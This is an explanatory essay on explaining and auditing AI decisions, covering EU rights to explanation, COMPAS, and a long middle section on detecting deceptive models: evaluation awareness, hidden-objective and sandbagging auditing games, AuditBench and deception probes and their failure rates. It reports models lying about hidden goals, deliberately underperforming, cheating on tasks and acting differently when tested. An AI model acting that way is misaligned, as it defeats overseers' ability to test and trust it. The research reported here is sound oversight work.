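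The right covers decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can't easily avoid it by buying scores from someone else. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* goes further in one respect by also covering decisions that people make based on a high-risk AI system's output. It entitles those affected to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This wording does not clearly require an account of the model's internal computation.

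The original timetable, shown with the text of the European Union's *Article 86*, starts the right on 2 August 2026. Days before that, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. For credit scoring, recruitment and law enforcement, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cobalt notes. The amendment did not change Article 86, so the right formally applies already, but it probably has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. Even then, a bank may owe nothing under the Act for a system it was already using before December 2027, unless it significantly changes the design.

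### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin thinks institutions making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation added afterwards is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It can't be completely faithful, because then it would be equivalent to the original and nobody would need the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten. That might be tolerable for a researcher studying general trends, but an applicant who is refused is owed the reason for that particular decision.

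An imitation of a model can also match its predictions for different reasons. Suppose a model predicts crime from age and past convictions, both of which are correlated with race. A second model could reproduce many of those predictions using race, which would wrongly suggest that the first model used race.

Rudin's alternative for lending is a list of conditions, any one of which leads to refusal. One might be a short credit history combined with a past default, and another four past defaults. The full list could run to hundreds of conditions, but any one that applies is enough to explain a refusal. That condition is part of the actual calculation, so the bank doesn't have to guess at the reason. If several conditions apply, the bank should disclose them all, because an applicant who fixes only one may be refused again.

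Rudin argues that readable models are often as accurate as complex ones on data such as blood pressure, contrary to the usual objection. Her argument applies to income and debt too. In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Readable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. Rudin suggests that many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and that the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable.

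This argument is convincing for our bank, which mostly needs to weigh a few numbers and could do so without a language model. It is less convincing for tasks that depend on free text or images. Rudin does describe an image classifier that compares parts of a bird with parts of known birds and is about as accurate as the network it came from, but she accepts that readable models take more expertise and effort to build. Her proposed rule would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make companies report how well readable models do on the same task.

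### COMPAS and Eric Loomis

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in a car that had been used in a shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer and driving the car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. It rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

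In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge his COMPAS score because the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal because he could check the answers that went into the score, and the judge had enough other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that judges must not let COMPAS decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing the score must warn judges about its limitations, including the secret method.

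Checking the answers isn't always enough. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a mistake in his COMPAS questionnaire after the parole board turned him down in 2016. He couldn't show how much the mistake mattered, because he didn't know how the tool weighed each answer. He needed someone to run the calculation again with the right answer, not to explain all of it.

The secrecy bought very little accuracy. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS on records of about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It correctly predicted whether they would be arrested again within two years in about 65% of cases. A simple model that used only a person's age and number of past convictions was right in about 67%. Rudin presents a similarly accurate set of rules, which predicts a new arrest for anyone who is:

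- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three previous offences
- any age, with more than three previous offences

Simplicity also reduces mistakes. Rudin reports that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 2% for a model with two factors. The company behind COMPAS has replied that only six of the inputs affect the risk score, which would lower the figure to about 6%. Outsiders could be this wrong about the number of inputs, which is a good argument against secrecy.

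Rudin infers from COMPAS's documentation that people could understand the model if the company published it. Loomis couldn't get the reasons for his score because the model was a trade secret, and if Rudin is right, interpretability research would not have helped him. Under the procedure the Court of Justice later set out for credit scores, a court could at least have examined the calculation.

Publishing the rules wouldn't make them fair. Loomis also objected that COMPAS used his sex, and the first of Rudin's rules explicitly uses sex too. A young man with no criminal record could read exactly why the model rated him a risk and still think it outrageous to jail him for that reason, but he would know what to argue against.

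### The charge of a double standard

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people expect more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Nobody can inspect the processes in a loan officer's brain, and we accept an explanation in terms of the officer's beliefs and aims. Zerilli and his colleagues thought similar explanations should usually be enough for algorithms.

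Human explanations can be unreliable. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and others, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. A loan officer who sincerely explains a refusal could be just as wrong.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* compares AI systems to surgeons. Hospitals let surgeons operate because of their training, exams and results, without asking for a theory of how they think, and can withdraw permission if things go wrong. The paper also cites counterfactuals and notices of refusal as evidence that people can contest decisions made by opaque systems.

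Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022, in reply to the double-standard charge, that some situations justify stricter requirements for algorithms. Scale is one reason to agree. A prejudiced loan officer may harm a few hundred applicants, who can try another bank, whereas a model that many banks use could refuse the same person everywhere. People can also question a loan officer and hold them responsible for lying.

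In lending, the basic legal standard is the same for human and automated decisions. The duty to give specific reasons applied to human loan officers long before banks used neural networks. Judges also usually have to give reasons for their rulings, so an algorithm that takes over part of a judge's work should meet that standard rather than the one for surgeons, who don't have to justify each cut in writing.

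It is also practical to expect more accurate reasons from a model than from a person, because a model's reasons are easier to test. A bank can rerun a model on the same application with less debt in seconds, but a loan officer would remember the first version. Before the bank names debt as the reason for a refusal, it should check that lowering the debt changes the model's decision. This test is stricter than any a loan officer has to pass, and the bank can run it without looking inside the model.

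## Does detecting deception require looking inside the model?

If a model says it refused a loan because of the applicant's debt, the bank can check this by changing the debt figure and running the application again. It is harder to check what a model says about itself. If an auditor asks the loan model whether it secretly favours customers of one insurance company and it answers no, the auditor can't tell from the answer alone whether it is true, mistaken or a lie.

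### What counts as a lie

Here, a model deceives someone when it says something it believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses this definition, which is narrower than the everyday one because it leaves out true statements chosen to mislead. The definition depends on what the model believes, so a model that repeats an error from its training data isn't lying.

Nobody can observe a belief directly. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

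- The conversation contains clear evidence of it, such as the result of a calculation the model has just run.
- The model says it when it has no incentive to lie, and contradicts it only under pressure.
- The model could not have done well in its training without learning it.

A careful reader can catch a lie when the evidence is in the conversation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 claiming that its solutions to programming tasks used numbers slightly different from those in its code. The claims were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the automatic graders of raising false alarms. But the claims could be checked against the code, without looking at the model's activations.

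A denial of a hidden goal is different, because the same denial can be true from one model and false from another. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to assume that its user is a woman and to deny assuming anything. When a user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. When a user asked whether it knew their gender, it said it had no information. An ordinary model would honestly give the same reply, so the reply alone can't show whether a model is lying.

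A lie that no reader could spot in one conversation may become obvious when an overseer compares it with the model's behaviour in another. Black-box testing can therefore expose some false denials of a hidden goal, provided the goal affects what the model does while someone is checking.

### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). They scored the answers by AUC ("area under the curve"), the ranking measure also used for the breast-screening systems. Guessing gives 50% and perfect recognition 100%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

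These models recognised tests when someone asked them to. That doesn't show that they think about being tested while working, or that recognising a test changes what they do. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought doesn't settle either question, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. In both, an agent on a long task came across something like a warning or a restriction and had to decide how to respond. All six models behaved worse in the tests, though one might expect the opposite. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Giving it the right purpose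 shifted its results in one direction, and giving it a wrong purpose shifted them in the other. A model might, for instance, continue despite a warning because it thinks the test rewards persistence.

Fable 5.2 seems to behave better when told it is being tested. On one task that invited cheating, peralice found that it cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt opened with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded more to the test's purpose than to being tested, which would fit with OpenAI's result.

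Anthropic checks its models' activations for signs that they think they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the activations suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. But cheema complains that the report contains almost no information on whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount a good result.

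*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Declining to give a verdict may therefore be too cautious for some models, but an evaluator has no simple way to know which ones.

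OpenAI has started to track how differently models behave in tests and in real use. This needs only the models' outputs, although an outside auditor rarely has records of real use. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes another approach, which uses internal access. Tim Hua and colleagues adjusted the activations of a model that behaved differently whenever it recognised a test, and this made it behave during a test as it did with real users. The adjustment made a behavioural test more informative, and nobody had to detect deception from the activations themselves.

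Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows that black-box results cannot distinguish a good model from one that has a hidden goal but behaves perfectly whenever it might be in a test. Researchers have studied less extreme cases by building secrets into models and asking investigators to find them.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the secret objective of exploiting errors in the systems that score models' answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

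The three winning teams in this game used sparse autoencoders, and people often cite the result as a success for interpretability. Those teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the losing team could only talk to the model. The game therefore shows the value of having both kinds of access, but not how much either contributed by itself.

A team with the weights can look for internal features that suggest a topic to investigate. If it also has the training data, it can search for documents on that topic and learn what the model may have picked up from them. This search doesn't require looking inside the model. Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. This is some evidence that the weights added something the data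 did not, and it also gives auditors a reason to ask for the training data, which may be easier to use.

### The UK sandbagging game

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a harder game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests of ability, and the researchers could switch the full ability back on to confirm it was still there. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team, which didn't know which models were which, had to identify the sandbaggers.

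That team first spent 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. It then got another 80 hours, with permission to fine-tune the models. These were its verdicts:

| Model | Truth | Verdict before fine-tuning | Verdict after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | Harmless | Sandbagging |
| Oak | Sandbagging | Sandbagging | Harmless |
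| Maple | Harmless | Sandbagging | Harmless |
| Baobab | Harmless | Sandbagging | Sandbagging |
| Yew | Harmless | Sandbagging | Sandbagging |

The team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have been right about two or three on average. Five models are far too few to estimate how often these methods work, but the game shows how they can fail.

The probes correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on several tasks, but the investigators put the chance that it was sandbagging at only 25% and wrote that it was the only one of the five models that should be deployed. The investigators had reasons to distrust the probes. Double negatives had triggered them on a harmless model, and they responded no more strongly to Oak when it was underperforming. Cedar's transcripts also looked just like those of a less able model.

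The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that black-box methods were largely ineffective and that methods that look inside the model were more promising, though fragile. The black-box methods had mostly worked in a practice round with simpler models, whose mistakes looked deliberate. Their failure in the main game shows that they can't be relied on against a model that underperforms convincingly, though real sandbagging may not be as convincing.

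Fine-tuning was more useful for removing the sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. The team missed Oak only because it ran out of time to try this on one of the tasks. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. A model whose score rises from 50% to 75% after training on one worked example may have been hiding its ability, or it may just not have understood what kind of answer was expected. Treating every large improvement as proof of sandbagging will therefore produce false positives.

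This ambiguity hardly matters to an overseer who wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score shows that the model has the ability, whatever was suppressing it. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, therefore suggest that developers train models this way before testing them for dangerous abilities. The institute still wants to be able to detect sandbagging, because a model that hides its abilities may be deceptive in other ways.

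The method requires permission to train the model and at least one correct answer to train on, which may not exist for open-ended research. The examples also have to come from the task the model is sandbagging on, because training a model on tasks where it was already trying generally did not reduce its sandbagging on other tasks. A model that was sandbagging for reasons of its own might also resist the training.

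Taylor and Bloom doubt that their sandbagging models thought of themselves as sandbagging. If they are right, the models may not have been lying, in the sense of saying things they believed were false, and a deception probe would be the wrong tool for catching them. A model that had to work out when and how to underperform might be easier to catch, because its plans could show up in its chain of thought.

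### AuditBench

The sandbagging team knew what it was looking for, but an auditor more often has to work out what might be wrong. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to study that problem. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admit to these behaviours when asked.

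The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, that could chat with a model and, in most versions of the experiment, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw-text passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
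| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words someone else had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus activations pushed towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three successful tools are all black-box methods, and each used a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three methods did no better than chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the investigator never used it. A method may therefore look weak partly because the investigator uses it poorly.

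The second method worked very well on models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When asked to write the user's side of a conversation, these models wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs in one group. None of the internal tools helped with this behaviour.

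Internal tools did help in other cases. Some of the models are sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one set of runs, the investigator found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The figure was 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but it was 15 with two of the black-box tools.

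Across one group of 14 models, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they lowered it by nearly four percentage points among the models that were best at keeping their secrets. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. In other runs, the investigator had good evidence but failed to interpret it. For example, when the investigator examined a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles.

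AuditBench is good evidence that an auditor can find a hidden behaviour without looking inside the model, but weaker evidence about how well these tools would work in a real audit. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and nine of an auditor's ten guesses could be wrong without penalty, so the benchmark provides little evidence about false accusations. The researchers also created each behaviour with a small amount of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually.

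In AuditBench, the hidden behaviours were also visible in the models' outputs if the investigator asked the right question. In the sandbagging game, however, a model that convincingly imitated a weaker one produced outputs that looked the same as the weaker model's. This difference may explain why internal methods did relatively well in that game and relatively poorly in AuditBench.

### Probes on false denials

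The hardest test for a probe is a denial whose wording shows no sign of deception. Cooney and colleagues tried this with 13 trained models that had a hidden behaviour and denied it. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognised as honest. Guessing gives 50%. Two probes and a third detector, based on output probabilities, scored between 81% and 85% on models simply told to lie, but between 50% and 65% on the trained models.

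A language model that read the chain of thought did much better, at 82%. But this comparison was partly circular. To show that a model was lying, the researchers had to show that it believed something else, and their main evidence was its chain of thought. So they had picked lies that a reader of the chain of thought could catch. Any test of a lie detector has a version of this problem, because the researchers need some other way to identify the lies.

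In October 2026 Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, most of which showed a reader whether the model was lying, and tested them on denials that a reader could not judge. Seven of the test models came from Cooney and colleagues, and Hollinsworth's team made an eighth. When paying business customers ask this model about renting computer chips, it steers them towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so.

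In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of the same goal, but only one was lying. The researchers removed the chain of thought, so nothing in the text distinguished the lie from the true denial, but the probe still separated them with an AUC of 99.5%.

AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a probe ranks lies above honest answers, without setting a threshold for an alarm. Suppose a probe gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three honest answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. An overseer still has to choose a threshold. An alarm at 0.8 catches one of the two lies and flags no honest answers, while an alarm at 0.5 catches both lies but flags one of the three honest answers. The curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest answers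 flagged at every possible threshold.

A probe with a decent AUC can still perform badly if its threshold is in the wrong place. One probe that Cooney and colleagues tested had an AUC of 75% on the trained models but a balanced accuracy of only 52%. It tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary text, barely separated them.

At the threshold Hollinsworth and colleagues used for the identical denials, the probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest answers. The next table shows results for all eight models in a slightly different test, which compared each model's lies about its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The last two columns show the share of lies caught when the threshold was set to flag at most 2% of honest answers.

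| What the model does and denies | Probe's AUC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 100% | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 94% | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 91% | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 91% | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 90% | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 83% | 25% | 61% |
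| Assumes the user is a woman | 81% | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms at maths | 63% | 5% | 6% |

The probe caught almost every lie about Bird Labs, but its median detection rate across the eight models was 40%. Despite an AUC of 90%, it missed 83% of the lies from the self-promoting model.

Self-report, which doesn't use activations, did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether its last answer was truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". After a lie, a model that says "Yes" may still give "No" an unusually high probability. The median AUC was 91.3% for self-report and 90.8% for the probe, and self-report was clearly better on the two models that assume the user's gender. An overseer can't detect this kind of lie from the text of a denial, but one who can see the model's output probabilities may not need its activations. It is unclear whether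 self-report would still work on a model under strong pressure to appear honest.

These results contradict the earlier ones less sharply than the headline figures suggest. In the closest comparison, on models with the same seven behaviours, the best earlier probe had a median AUC of 75% and the new one 94%. The new probe reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, instead of one layer and one token, which seems to explain about half or more of the improvement. The two studies also used different training examples and honest answers for comparison, and nobody has separated those effects. On the model that underperforms at maths, the new probe did slightly worse than the earlier one.

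The Bird Labs model also shows a limit that a better probe might not overcome. It promotes the company only when its instructions say that the customer is on the business plan. When the customer is on the free plan, it behaves normally, and the probe hardly ever flagged its denials. Those results may be correct, since the model arguably has no such goal in that setting. But an auditor who tested the model only with free-plan customers would have found nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that a probe may miss a dangerous tendency that isn't active during the test, so evaluation awareness can be a problem for internal methods too.

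### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose our bank runs the probe on 100,000 answers, of which one in 1,000 is a lie. It catches 94% of lies and flags 3% of honest answers, as it did for the identical denials. There are 100 lies, so it catches 94. There are 99,900 honest answers, so it also flags 2,997 of those. Of 3,091 alarms, only 94 are real:

(0.94 × 0.001) / (0.94 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.999) ≈ 3%

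This is the same probe that looked almost perfect earlier, but lies are now rare, so even a small error rate on honest answers produces far more alarms than the lies do. If one answer in ten were a lie, 78% of alarms would be real. With one lie in 1,000 answers, the bank would have to cut the false-positive rate from 3% to about 0.09% before half of its alarms were real.

A probe like this can still be useful. It flags about 3,100 of the 100,000 answers, including 94 of the 100 lies, so the bank could send those to a slower, more careful check. If the second check were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about half of the answers that both checks flagged would be lies. But two probes trained on similar data will probably make many of the same mistakes.

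Auditing a whole model differs from monitoring single answers because the auditor can ask many questions. Suppose a model with a hidden goal lies every time someone asks about it. The probe should flag about 19 of 20 such denials, but fewer than one of 20 from an honest model. This would be overwhelming evidence if the probe's errors were independent, but they may not be. In the sandbagging game, one harmless habit repeatedly set off the probes on the same model, so asking 20 more questions would only have repeated the error. The number of models in the table, eight, therefore matters more for judging a probe as an auditing tool than the thousands of answers they gave.

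### Is a working probe a form of understanding?

A successful deception probe shows that a model's activations differ when it lies. It doesn't show how the model produces the lie, and it may respond to something that merely accompanies lying. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, note that earlier probes often flagged fiction and role-play. They tested simple probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B. A standard probe averaged an AUC of 69%, and the best single alternative reached 72%. Choosing the best probe for each collection raised the average to 80%, though the researchers chose with hindsight. On one collection, the standard probe scored 37%, which means it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

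One research team concludes that deception takes different forms inside a model, and that developers should choose probes for the particular kind of lie they are worried about. Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success using a wider range of examples and a more complex probe, so this variety may be less of an obstacle than it seemed. Neither study explains what the probes detect.

The failure on the maths model shows why that matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspected that the model didn't have its goal in mind when someone asked about it with no lead-in. They gave it a maths question, let it answer in its usual way, and then asked about the goal. The probe's AUC rose from 63% to 93%. It is useful to know that the probe works under this condition, but they learned this by experiment after the probe had failed. A mechanistic understanding might have let them predict the failure.

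Turning a model's activations into text doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the model. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested a method that turns activations into short English explanations. Two small models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then again without it, to show whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple probe could detect the hint's effect from the activations, though it didn't explain it. The explanations never mentioned the hint, so people or models relying on them would have learned little about its effect.

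Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found a similar gap at Anthropic. They asked AI agents to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's answer. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Such tools can still help, since an activation oracle did well on several of the false denials. But an internal method should have to outperform a careful reading of the transcript before anyone concludes that it provides insight.

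An overseer may not need to understand a signal to use it for catching lies. The blood test for lithium is useful without such understanding, but doctors could check it on real patients. Lie detectors can't be checked the same way because nobody has a collection of models that learned to deceive by themselves. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". The weak hope seems realistic, but Cooney and colleagues considered the strong one well out of reach. The FAR.AI results make the weak hope more plausible, but they don't fulfil the strong one, because the probe misses most lies from six of eight test models and half from a seventh.

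### Nanda's argument and the replies

There is a simple argument that only internal methods can detect deception in very advanced AI. A sufficiently capable deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. Neel Nanda, who worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to believe this argument but came out against it in 2025. He thought it applied a strict standard to black-box methods but not to interpretability.

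Nanda expected neither approach to become highly reliable for superintelligent systems, by which he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. His main reasons for doubting internal methods were:

- Current tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is really doing to check their explanations against.
- Models seem to contain many messy special-case rules as well as the tidy mechanisms that researchers like to study.
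- Finding one deceptive mechanism shows that it exists, but failing to find one doesn't show that there is none.
- A capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

He wanted researchers to keep using interpretability as one of several imperfect methods whose mistakes differ. Two checks that each miss 10% of lies will together miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but the second check adds nothing if it misses the same lies as the first. So a probe that is no better than a language model reading the transcript could still be useful if it catches different lies. He also admitted that he couldn't predict what large numbers of AIs doing research might discover, so his pessimism was mainly about research by people.

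Some people replied that internal evidence may be necessary even if it isn't sufficient. Santos-Grueiro's theorem supports this view, but only for a model that never reveals its deception in a test. Nanda's suggestion of using internal methods to improve black-box tests suits this case, because changing what a model believes about its situation might lead it to reveal its deception.

Another reply was that overseers could ask whether signs of deception increase or decrease from one generation of models to the next, instead of examining a whole model. That is easier, but the answer would be hard to interpret. If a probe fires less often on a new model, the model may lie less or the probe may work less well on it.

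A more ambitious suggestion was to understand 99.9% of a model and run only that part, leaving out whatever might hide in the rest. Critics pointed out that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of the behaviour of the tiny components they describe. Nanda also worried that even the well-understood part could contain many small rules that together do something unexpected.

Other replies were less optimistic than Nanda about black-box methods. He put some weight on reading the chain of thought, but several people doubted that future models would keep reasoning in readable language. One commenter also noted that companies put far more effort into making commercial models sound friendly and trustworthy than researchers put into the models they test these methods on. A commercial model's words may therefore reveal less. This is a fair objection to reading too much into AuditBench,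 where the best methods worked by getting models to write text outside their usual role.

People may also not believe an alarm based on activations alone. In the sandbagging game, the investigators had such a signal for Cedar and still recommended deploying the model. A developer who had to delay a profitable model would have an even stronger reason to dismiss the probe as faulty. To persuade other people, an investigator may need to use the internal signal to find behavior that anyone can see. The AuditBench agent did this when features about AI governance led it to ask about specific laws.

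## What evidence is enough to approve a system for use?

An overseer deciding whether to approve a system rarely has all the evidence they would like, and waiting for more can delay a system that would have helped people. How much evidence they need depends on what the system will do. A model that only screens one bank's loan applications can cause harm in far fewer ways than a model that anyone can use for anything.

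### The rule of three

For a defined use, an overseer can often decide from a record of trials. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The overseer can't observe *p*, but can reject values that would have made a clean record very unlikely. The usual limit is the value that gives a clean record a 5% chance:

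(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes all *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 clean results, that bound is about 1%. The bound is still useful after a few failures, rising to about 4.7/*n* after one and 6.3/*n* after two.

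In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to approve AI systems using a method adapted from aircraft certification. Testers would calculate an upper bound on a system's failure rate, which they can do without access to the model's internals. In their view, laws such as the EU AI Act require developers to show that a system is safe but don't give them a method for producing the numbers. The bound provides a number, but someone still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable for each use, since one failure in 100 would be fine for film recommendations but terrible for drug doses.

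### Driverless cars

Rare failures take a long time to rule out. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate, where *n* is the number of miles driven, gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would support the same claim about injuries.

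By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is strong evidence about serious injuries, but the evidence about deaths was much weaker. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would only support an upper bound of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. At least two crashes involving Waymo's cars had killed someone, both after another vehicle ran into the Waymo car, and two deaths raise the bound to about 5. The cars may well be much less deadly than human drivers, but showing this from deaths alone would take several hundred million more miles.

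Getting these figures did not require anyone to explain how the software chooses its actions, but relying on them assumes that the trials resemble real use. Miles in sunny Phoenix are poor evidence about driving in snow, and miles driven by last year's software are weaker evidence about this year's. An average can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. No child was hurt, so the problem did not appear in the injury figures. Waymo recalled its software to fix it.

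### Approving a use instead of a model

A model can do well on most of a job and badly on one part of it. *The Checking Problem* (2026) compares four language models on office tasks in regulated firms. One model, whose weights are publicly available, scored 93% across all the tasks but only 32% on reconciliation (checking whether financial records agree). The other three scored between 92% and 99% on reconciliation. The weaker model did about as well as chance at judging whether a statement reconciled, and it gave the correct size of the discrepancy far less often. A firm that compared only the overall averages would hardly have noticed a difference between the four models.

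A firm can still use a model that makes mistakes if its staff catch them at a reasonable cost. *The Checking Problem* therefore measures the share of answers a person still has to inspect. The reviewer starts with the answers that have the lowest stated confidence. The firm chooses a confidence cut-off using half of the test cases, then applies it to the other half, to imitate a pilot followed by real work. If the answers come without a stated confidence, the reviewer has no way to decide which to inspect first.

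People can also misjudge which tasks an AI does well. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' speed and quality on many tasks. But on one complex management problem, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who did not. This is a good reason to approve a system for specific tasks, even when its users are experts.

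### Six conditions for approval

*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous position paper from 2026, argues that understanding a model's mechanism should not decide whether people may use it. The paper accepts that internal evidence is valuable. Its "fallacy" is the further step of making that evidence the decisive test. Explaining how a system works doesn't establish that anyone will notice when it fails, answer for the harm or switch it off. The paper proposes six conditions instead:

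| Condition | What an overseer would look for |
|---|---|
| Scope | Most real requests fall within the approved use |
| Independent checks | Someone can check the outputs, by proof, observation or institutional review |
| Monitoring | A statistically valid plan for detecting failures after release |
| Accountability | A named party is responsible |
| Appeal | Affected people can get reasons and challenge a decision |
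| Revocation | Agreed triggers for withdrawing the system, and a named person who decides |

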